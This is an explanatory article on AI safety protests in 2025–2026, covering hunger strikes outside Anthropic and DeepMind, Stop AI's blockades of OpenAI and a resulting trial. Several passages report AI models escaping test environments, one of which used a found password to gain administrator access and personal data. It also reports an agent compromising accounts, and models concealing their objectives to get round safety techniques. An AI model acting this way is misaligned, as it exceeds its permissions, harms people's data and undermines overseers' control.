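# Hunger strikes, blockades and the dispute over protest tactics in the AI safety movement

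## The movement, its demands and the events of autumn 2026

The AI safety movement is a loose set of researchers, campaigners and donors who work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, which many of them believe could be human extinction. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, spent a tenth day on hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Most people in the movement would not do this. They do research, lobby politicians, talk to people they know inside the companies, and sometimes go to a lawful rally. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, published that morning in the local newspaper Mission Local, Pho (2026) remarked on the gap between how urgent these people think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

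### What the protesters are afraid of

The fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Companies train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so nobody can say exactly what goals a system will end up with. If a system's goals differ from human ones, and it is more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may not be able to stop it. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious. Morgan (2026), in a report on the protesters for the magazine UnHerd, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates humans in the process. Others in the movement worry more about misuse, such as someone using a powerful system to start a war or spread a disease.

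Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In 2023 the chief executives of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That is a personal judgement, with no record of past cases to check it against.

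The evidence is better for the narrower claim that companies have trouble containing what they build. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models did this during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the tasks they were given, or that they tried to evade oversight. The incidents do not settle whether a future system would turn against people.

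Recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes the protesters more afraid because it could shorten the time left. RSI means AI systems designing or training more capable successors, which then do the same. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next one. The following generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole endless series fits within two years. Real research would not follow such a regular pattern, since experiments need chips and take time however clever the researcher is. Much of the disagreement about RSI is over how far those limits would slow it.

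Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* predicts that recursive self-improvement (RSI) will bring a hundred years of AI progress in a single year, with no human left in the loop who understands whether the systems are safe. It gives no calculation for the figure. Anthropic is more guarded, saying that RSI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). But Anthropic has also told investors that each version of Claude "assists in building the next", so part of the process already exists.

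### What they ask for

The demands differ in how much AI development they would stop. Team Human, a campaign fronted by online video creators, has perhaps the easiest one to sign, a pledge titled *#TeamHuman* that calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

A ban on RSI is more specific. Under Ban RSI's version, companies could keep using today's models in their research, but they could not use a stronger model to build its own successor. Progress would continue at its present rate. The campaigners say a full, coordinated pause would be better, and they describe their own demand as a first step and a bare minimum. They reject waiting and banning only AI that surpasses humans, saying that nobody knows where that threshold is and that a pause right at it would be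 fragile.

A pause would stop companies from developing stronger systems for a time, but some protesters want a permanent stop. Callender wants Anthropic to give up RSI and stop developing AI altogether. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender also wants the company to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.

Treaties come up so often because of the objection that a company or country that stops alone may just hand the lead to a rival. Amodei wrote in September that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and wants the whole industry to do it together. Ban RSI's campaigners reply that if everyone waits for someone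 else to move first, everyone loses. They add that China can steal American progress anyway, and cite a small startup that they say needed only 12 hours to hack Anthropic's internal chat system. The theft argument weakens the case for racing, since a lead that others can steal is worth less, but it does not show that others would stop if one company did, which a treaty or law is supposed to ensure.

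### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to campaign for an international pause on the most powerful AI systems. The group is the law-abiding wing of the street movement. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Morgan that the movement has always been "extremely peaceful".

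Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and started Stop AI around 2024 because they wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. Reichstadter had already gone on hunger strike over climate change. Stop AI wants a permanent and binding international ban on both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, which means AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. It openly favours breaking the law, so long as nobody gets hurt, and its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and became leader in the autumn of 2025, thinks that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and the group now also talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, alongside extinction.

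Ban RSI is a single-demand campaign that came together around Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. According to Tadepalli's *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), the organisers planned its rally only a couple of days ahead. They published no rule on lawbreaking with their call to the rally. They told participants to bring one other person and a sign reading "PAGE 32", after the page of the prospectus on which Anthropic mentions existential risk.

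Irreplaceable leads a much broader coalition under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partner organisations. Most did not start out in AI safety, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. Stop the AI Race is one of the few that did. The coalition's complaints include stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance, as well as the danger to human life. Its model is the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. Irreplaceable asks people to sign a petition and walk out. Its call to action, like Ban RSI's, has no stated rule on lawbreaking.

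The movement has put most of its effort elsewhere. Morgan writes that people worried about AI have traditionally worked with companies, research centres and think tanks, and have been cautious about campaigning because they want to be taken seriously. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field and thinks the time left to slow AI down is probably short. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of Irreplaceable's partner groups, and so is not a neutral source, but the movement's long preference for working with institutions makes the underfunding easy to believe.

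### From petition to hunger strike

The easiest thing a worried person can do is sign a petition or write to a politician. Wiblin (2026) makes the case for this in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a list of projects for ordinary people from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. Wiblin argues that politicians will act when it is, because they are scared of being blamed for a disaster.

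A rally takes an afternoon. A walkout, in which people leave work or classes together, is a somewhat bigger commitment and may annoy an employer. Irreplaceable called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October 2026. The two drastic tactics are blockades and hunger strikes, nonviolent acts that put the protester's own health or liberty at risk. In a blockade, people use their bodies to close an entrance. Reporters call this a "human barricade". In a hunger strike, a person publicly refuses food until somebody meets a demand or the striker gives up.

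People often use "civil disobedience" and "direct action" interchangeably for these tactics. Civil disobedience is deliberate, public and usually nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. Direct action is protest that tries to stop or obstruct an activity itself, rather than only asking others to stop it. Blocking the door of an AI company is normally both. A hunger strike on a public pavement is normally neither, because the striker breaks no law and obstructs nobody, though it may be more dangerous to the protester than a blockade. PauseAI's rule therefore clearly excludes blockades, but a requirement to obey the law does not by itself exclude hunger strikes. Whether a tactic is legal is a separate question from whether it is extreme, so people in the movement can agree on one and disagree on the other.

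### Why protest grew in autumn 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

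People had resigned over safety from both companies before, but the reaction from those who stayed was more unusual. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Sceptics have long suspected that such talk is meant to make the product sound all-powerful, and Coxon said that his fears were no "marketing stunt". The suspicion is more plausible when the speaker is a chief executive than when he has just given up his job.

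Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so the law required it to tell investors what might go wrong. Two days after Coxon's posts, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) playfully imagined how the lawyers would word a risk factor about ending civilisation. The actual filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October. It told investors that people, including some within the company, had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that these risks would grow as AI took over more of AI research. It also disclosed that Anthropic's models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

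Readers disagreed about the filing. Mills calls it unusually candid, and its risk section runs to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and doesn't quite say who believes in it, while RSI is the core of the business plan. The passages that Ban RSI's campaigners picked out support his point about the business plan, since Anthropic presents Claude's part in building the next Claude as one of its biggest advantages over competitors. A risk factor is weak evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers have every reason to list anything shareholders might later sue over. But protesters could now point passers-by to a page in the filing instead of having to persuade them that the fear was respectable.

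On 5 November METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The company can meet the threshold by either observing a large enough speed-up or expecting one, and Anthropic said that it was relying on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The statement was therefore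 a forecast, though Anthropic was the company best placed to make it.

On 18 November, public figures denounced Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The next day, as trading opened in Anthropic's public offering, the largest ever, more than 100 people, including Coxon, rallied outside the company's headquarters, and police arrested about four. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) justified targeting Anthropic by arguing that its example was pushing other companies to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that OpenAI would be less set on RSI if Anthropic were less set on it.

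The crowd was unusual for a protest. One sign read "What did METR see?", presumably a joke about the redactions, and another read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli found the event encouraging on the whole but thought it would look like a family squabble to a reporter. Some of the protesters did know and like people who worked in the building.

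On 24 November the news site Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. The report came five days after the rally and a day after Callender began the hunger strike, so it cannot have prompted either, but it gave the protesters still outside the building a reason to think that some of the people inside agreed with them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down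 or hold back.

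## The hunger strikes of 2025 and 2026

Before Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, held one there for 30 days in September 2025. Within about two weeks of his first day, three other people had begun hunger strikes, two in London and one in India.

### Reichstadter at Anthropic, September 2025

Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to the building on 1 September. After dinner the night before, he took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). His hunger strike in April 2022, which called on the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, had lasted 14 days. This time he had no organisation behind him. Morgan reports that he had left Stop AI in August amid internal disputes,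 though he still faced trial with another member over protests at OpenAI.

Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. In his statement, published on the forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, Reichstadter said that people were already using AI to do serious harm, so his case rested on present harm as well as a prediction about superintelligence.

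The first demand would have ended Anthropic's main business, and it is hard to imagine a company agreeing to that because one man was fasting outside. Reichstadter's other request was much smaller. On the first day he gave the lobby security guard a letter asking Amodei to meet him, and he told the Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed. A meeting would have taken an hour of Amodei's time and perhaps embarrassed him. Two weeks in, Anthropic had not publicly responded. Morgan wrote the following February that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind ever did.

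Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days. In his closing message he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race and blamed "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting it.

### London and India

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September 2025. Denys Sheremet, a student, travelled from Amsterdam to join him a couple of days later. Trazzi's statement, posted online as *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, opens with support for Reichstadter and makes a similar general appeal to managers, directors and employees. Unlike Reichstadter, he asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that the lab would stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones) if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too.

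Press accounts differ on when Trazzi ended his hunger strike. The best evidence is his post on X from Thursday 11 September, about a week after he started, which The San Francisco Standard quotes: "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues". He had fainted, and two doctors had recommended that he stop. Some of the confusion may come from Reichstadter, who told the Standard's reporter that Trazzi had suspended the strike, which sounds as if he might resume it. Sheremet may have added to the confusion by continuing his own strike at the same spot. He stopped on 23 September after 16 days, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*.

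Hassabis did not make the statement during the strike. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, a post introducing his own 22-minute documentary about the strike, Trazzi (2026) still counts the protest as a success. He cites coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and internal support from DeepMind employees. The support is harder to assess than the coverage, which is easy to check, because he gives no names or numbers in the post. Some employees were probably sympathetic, but DeepMind made no concession.

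Samuel Shadrach, 24, from Bengaluru, the graduate in ThePrint's headline, streamed his fast on YouTube instead of striking outside a company's office. He wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty pausing AI research, and he said he would have considered striking outside an AI company if somebody had solved his visa and funding problems. He committed to fasting for at least 18 days. Asked whether he was seeking attention, he replied in his post *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* that he was. By day 13, the comments on his channel were more about his health than about AI, which was not quite what he wanted.

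Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the strikes. Reichstadter fasting alone would probably have drawn less coverage than several people fasting in different countries, so his largest effect in 2025 may have been on other protesters. Trazzi took the idea from him, and Shadrach interviewed him for his channel.

### City Hall, then Anthropic again

Reichstadter went on hunger strike again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. A city has much less power over AI development than a state or national government, but its officials, unlike Anthropic's managers, answer to voters.

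Callender began his hunger strike on 23 November, four days after the rally at Anthropic's stock market listing. He had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. A second person, whom TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) names as Sky Parker, joined on the second day and planned to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving, several more people sat with Callender around a table with empty plates.

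Press reports differ on how long the strike has lasted. On 27 November, Davis correctly wrote that it was entering its fifth day, while TechSpot wrote that it was entering its third. Callender posted on Thanksgiving, 26 November, that it was day 4, which fits both his first update on the 23rd and Pho's count of day 8 on 30 November. The trade press was repeating an update that Callender had given on day 3.

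TechSpot gives the fullest account of his conditions for leaving. He listed eight and said that any one would be enough.

| Who or what could bring it about | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone" |
| Anthropic | A halt to all its AI research, development and training, with at least 80% of its cash and revenue going into lobbying for a bilateral treaty |
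| Governments | Ratification of a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training |
| California or the federal government | Use of executive powers to halt RSI within the United States |
| Callender | A decision that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition |
| Any researcher | A credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions |
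| Outside events | A collapse of civil infrastructure that lasts more than 72 hours |
| Callender's health | Deterioration past limits that he has set for himself |

Anthropic could end the strike in any of eight ways. One is to stop developing AI and spend most of its money on lobbying, which would be an absurdly ambitious demand if it were the only option. Another is to issue the warning alone, which would let the company keep training models.

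Callender wants Anthropic's warning to go beyond its alarming title and explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. He also wants it to state how long researchers have been discussing human extinction and refer users to an incident in which an agent from OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, compromised accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

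The heading contains only claims that Amodei believes, and Anthropic has already mentioned existential risk to its investors. But few customers read a share prospectus, while a notice on every product would reach everyone who uses Claude. Rival products would carry no such notice, which is probably why Callender says he would take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic put up the warning.

Anthropic can do nothing about the two conditions that depend on governments. A treaty would need at least two countries to negotiate and ratify it, which normally takes far longer than a person can live without food. Executive action could in principle come much faster. Callender has asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and push for a special legislative session on RSI. A session would be only a step towards meeting his condition that a government actually halt RSI, because legislators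 would still have to pass something.

Under the other four conditions, Callender would end his strike without any concession from Anthropic, for example if he changes his mind about how to spend his time or becomes too ill. The condition about decision-making is the strangest. Presumably he thinks a better theory of how agents choose would make advanced AI easier to control, or would at least give him something more useful to work on.

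Callender's strike was still under way on 2 December, its tenth day. Anthropic had not immediately responded to Davis's request for comment. According to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), Callender says he talked to several Anthropic staff and found them sympathetic. The account deserves little weight because it is a third-hand report of his own impression, and the same article garbles other parts of the story.

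### How a hunger strike puts pressure on its target

Most pressure tactics hurt the target. A boycott reduces a company's revenue, and a blockade keeps its staff out of the building. A hunger strike directly harms only the striker. The company can ignore it and carry on as before, so the strike exerts pressure only if somebody cares what happens to the striker.

A hunger strike might work because the people with power over the decision care what happens to the striker. A commenter under Shadrach's post said the traditional logic is that the target has enough of a conscience not to want to watch the striker die. Reichstadter was plainly hoping for something like this. Over a video call, he told Sheremet the story of Abraham, who bargains with God to spare Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

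AI companies are unusual targets for this kind of appeal, because many of their employees already accept the striker's main premise. At least one Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, says in public that the company's own products may kill everyone, and the Axios report of November 2026 suggests that many of his colleagues have serious doubts. A striker outside Anthropic has to persuade the staff that they are responsible for the danger and can do something about it, though he may not need to persuade them that it is real. Those who join an AI company out of fear of AI usually answer that somebody less careful would otherwise do the work.

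A hunger strike might also move the public. A person starving on a pavement attracts reporters, who have to explain what he is afraid of. This publicity can work even if nobody at the company feels anything, as long as readers worry enough to press politicians. It can also work when nobody is expected to die. Shadrach announced at the start that he would not fast to death. When the same commenter asked what would then move anyone to act, he answered that his life was already clearly worse and that he wanted the attention of the broader public, not only of people at the labs.

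A hunger strike also threatens its target, because if the striker dies, people may blame the target and the movement may gain a martyr. A company that cared only about its own interests would compare the harm from giving in with the harm from waiting. The harm from waiting is the bad press during the strike, plus the damage a death would do multiplied by the probability of a death. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for 40 days or more.

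Most of the AI strikers have kept the risk of death low and have said so in public. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. Shadrach ruled out a fatal fast unless superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a year. Callender has set limits to protect his health. These choices are humane, but they leave the strikes dependent on conscience and publicity. Reichstadter spoke of continuing indefinitely, which was closer to the traditional threat of fasting to death, and Anthropic waited until he stopped.

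A company is also harder to blame than a prison when a hunger striker comes to harm. A government controls a prisoner's food, medical care and often the conditions he is protesting. Anthropic has no such control over a man who sits outside its office and can leave whenever he likes. Many people would hold him responsible for what happened to him, or ask why his friends had not stopped him.

### What the demand costs the target

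The demands also differed in how much the target would give up by agreeing, and in this respect Trazzi's was the cleverest of the four made to AI companies and governments in 2025 and November 2026. DeepMind could have kept going without breaking its word if even one major competitor refused to stop. If they all agreed, DeepMind would have had to stop, but so would its rivals, which removes the usual objection that stopping hands them the lead.

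If every major company made a promise like this, all of them would have to stop, although none had offered to stop alone. Each would have agreed to halt if the others agreed to halt, so the condition in every promise would be met. The promise can still look empty, since the other companies were very unlikely to agree. The wording matters a great deal because Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop if the others agreed to stop. If he had asked it to stop after they had stopped, every company could have waited for another to go first.

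The promise would have been easy to evade. Companies could have argued about which of them count as major, especially if some are Chinese, or about what counts as a frontier model. They would also have needed a way to check that nobody was training one in secret. But the promise would still have put some pressure on DeepMind, because a lab that says it would stop if it safely could is admitting that there is a reason to stop. Employees, politicians and journalists would have kept reminding Hassabis of it, which was presumably what Trazzi wanted.

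Apart from the explanation he wanted from Amodei, Reichstadter's three demands were far harder to grant. His request for a meeting required less than anything Trazzi asked for, but it was no more successful, which suggests that the size of the concession was not the main obstacle. A company that gives one hunger striker what he wants has to consider whether others will follow, and the September 2025 strikes had just shown how quickly one can lead to another. Callender's plan to move on to OpenAI makes this worry more reasonable. The warning Callender wanted was a moderate demand. Unlike the promise Trazzi wanted, it would bind Anthropic immediately, whatever its competitors did, but it would not stop any research.

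### The danger to the striker

People usually measure hunger strikes against the one by Irish republican prisoners in 1981. The prisoners, in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, wanted the British government to stop treating them as ordinary criminals. Their demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. Bobby Sands stopped eating on 1 March, and others joined at intervals so that the pressure would build and a new man could replace anyone who died. Sands won a seat in the British parliament during his fast. He died on 5 May, after 66 days.

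Nine more men died by 20 August. The ten fatal fasts lasted between 46 and 73 days, most of them around 60. Margaret Thatcher's government refused to concede while the strike continued. The strike ended on 3 October, after some families had begun to authorise medical treatment for men who had lost consciousness. Within days the government allowed prisoners to wear their own clothes, and it later granted most of the other demands in some form. The Irish strikers got much of what they wanted, but only after ten deaths, and they already had many supporters outside the prison.

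The World Medical Association, in its *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers*, warns doctors that prolonged fasting can kill or cause permanent damage. The body uses up its stored sugar within a day or two, then burns fat and, increasingly, its own protein, including heart muscle. Blood pressure falls, and people become weak and dizzy. A lack of vitamin B1 can injure the brain and leave survivors with lasting memory and balance problems. Vitamins and electrolytes supply no energy or protein, so a striker who takes them is still starving.

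Hunger strikers can die after they start eating again, even if their demands have been met. Mehanna, Moledina and Travis described refeeding syndrome in the *BMJ* in 2008. In this condition, the return of food to a starved body causes sudden shifts in fluids and salts that can be fatal. As the body starts to process carbohydrate again, cells draw phosphate, potassium and magnesium out of the blood, and the heart may fail or lose its rhythm. Ending a long fast therefore needs medical supervision.

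None of the AI strikers is known to have died or suffered permanent injury. But Trazzi fainted within about a week, and after 13 days Shadrach wrote that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking" him. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, about two-thirds as long as the shortest fatal fast of 1981, which lasted 46 days. If Callender continued, he would reach day 40 on 1 January 2027 and day 46 on 7 January. He has said he would stop sooner if his health fell past his limits. Starvation can impair judgement, so such limits are safer if someone else monitors them too.

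## Blockades, arrests and trials

Stop AI began its blockades a year before Reichstadter's fast at Anthropic, and their target was OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Stop AI listed three blockades from the autumn of 2024 in a public invitation to the trial it expected. On 12 September, members blocked the road outside OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October, they blocked OpenAI's entrance at 575 Florida Street. All three dates were weekdays, when staff would normally have been at work. KALW (2025), a San Francisco public radio station, reported that the group's aim that year was to stop employees from going to work.

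### The chained doors

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, a day when OpenAI's offices were closed. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock OpenAI's doors and invited everyone who agreed to join in. Reichstadter chained and locked the handles of the front door with a steel chain, then sat down in front of the door with several others.

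Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, was one of the people sitting there. She had met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a pro-Palestine protest and told Morgan that the trouble with AI came from "corporations running the world". She was therefore a more typical left-wing activist than most people in the AI safety movement.

OpenAI called the police. According to *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, from the San Francisco District Attorney's Office, officers told the protesters they were on private property but could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When the protesters refused, the officers gave them citations ordering them to appear in court and cut the chain off the door.

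### From the arrests to a jail sentence

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with misdemeanours. The three admitted blocking the doors and told KQED that they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury had considered whether AI might cause human extinction. In November 2025 an investigator working for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and handed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena to testify. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December.

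Kirchner, a defendant who had just broken with Stop AI, missed a hearing on 21 November, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter, another defendant, went back to OpenAI on 4 December, although a judge had ordered him to keep away from the premises. Police arrested him again, and the next day he was in the county jail without bond. A protester who keeps going back can therefore move quickly from a citation to a court order, and then to jail for breaking that order.

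The trial was postponed from December to January and eventually to June 2026, when Kaufmyn stood trial alone, the first Stop AI member to be tried in San Francisco. About 20 members attended a press conference beforehand on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF, the local outlet that published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, was the only one to come in response to the group's press release. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days.

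The jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. (The last offence also covers unlawful assemblies, so the verdict does not mean that anybody rioted.) District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end.

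Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would have to serve seven. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order. Mishaan also said that the judge, Michael Begert, had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. That would leave three of the four convictions standing.

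Kaufmyn went to jail in August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* includes a telephone interview with her from the county jail and describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail the previous December, so she is more accurately the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest. The programme also lists interfering with a business among her offences, which is probably the count that Begert had dismissed.

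Some supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk", according to *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026), a human rights group's statement condemning the sentence. Seven days was far below the maximum and seems fairly lenient for somebody who could have avoided arrest by moving a few feet. But it put a retired teacher in jail for sitting outside a closed office, and her supporters could reasonably find that shocking.

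### The necessity defence

Stop AI had intended from the start to argue necessity, the defense that breaking the law was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. A defendant who pleads necessity asks the jury to excuse the act rather than denying it.

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) is the model instruction that judges in the state read to juries. It has six elements:

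1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

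The defendant has to prove that each of the six elements is more likely true than not. But the jury considers the defence only if the judge instructs it to, and the judge is required to give that instruction only when there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find all six elements proved. Protesters usually fail at this stage.

Someone who blocks the door of an AI company can meet three of the elements fairly easily. Nobody in Stop AI built the systems they fear. It would also be hard to argue that a locked door is a greater danger than human extinction, although a chain could trap people inside during a fire. Seated protesters pose less of that risk because they can get up. Few people who have listened to Kaufmyn or Reichstadter would doubt their sincerity, but the fourth element requires them to have believed that the blockade itself was necessary, not only that AI is dangerous.

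#### Was it an emergency?

In November 2025 Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. That is a long time by the standards of the necessity defence, which courts developed for cases such as a prisoner escaping because another inmate is about to kill him.

The protesters' best answer is that people may need to act well before the harm occurs. If a company is building something that nobody could switch off once it was finished, waiting until then would be too late. Reichstadter made roughly this point when he said that the companies were pushing everyone towards a cliff edge and that nobody knew how close it was.

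Opponents of nuclear weapons had at least as good an argument for necessity as AI protesters, since a nuclear war could have begun on any day with a few minutes' warning, but they lost in *People v. Weber* (1984). The protesters had trespassed and blocked streets at a weapons company and a submarine base. The appeal judges, in the San Diego Superior Court, held that necessity requires an immediate fear, and that a cause or a possibility is not enough. They worried that otherwise hungry people could loot markets and unemployed people could rob banks. One of the two trial judges had let the jury consider necessity. The jury still convicted, and the appeal judges said he should not have given the instruction.

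A more recent ruling makes the necessity defence harder to use for anyone who plans a blockade. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, helped organise mass trespasses at a chicken farm and a duck farm in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. On 30 April 2026, about six weeks before the verdict against Kaufmyn, the state appeal court that covers San Francisco held that he could not claim necessity. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (Simpson, 2026), a lawyer's summary written for farm owners, sets out the court's reasons. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a vet and trained teams well in advance, and the court thought this undermined any claim of an emergency.

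The court's point about planning is stronger if it is about lawful alternatives, because people who have weeks to train for a trespass also have weeks to try something lawful. The same objection applies to a group that brings a chain, a padlock and a bullhorn to an office on a Saturday. Planning does not really show that there is no emergency, since fire brigades also plan.

#### Was there a lawful alternative?

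This is probably the hardest element for Stop AI. The police had offered the protesters a lawful alternative a few feet away.

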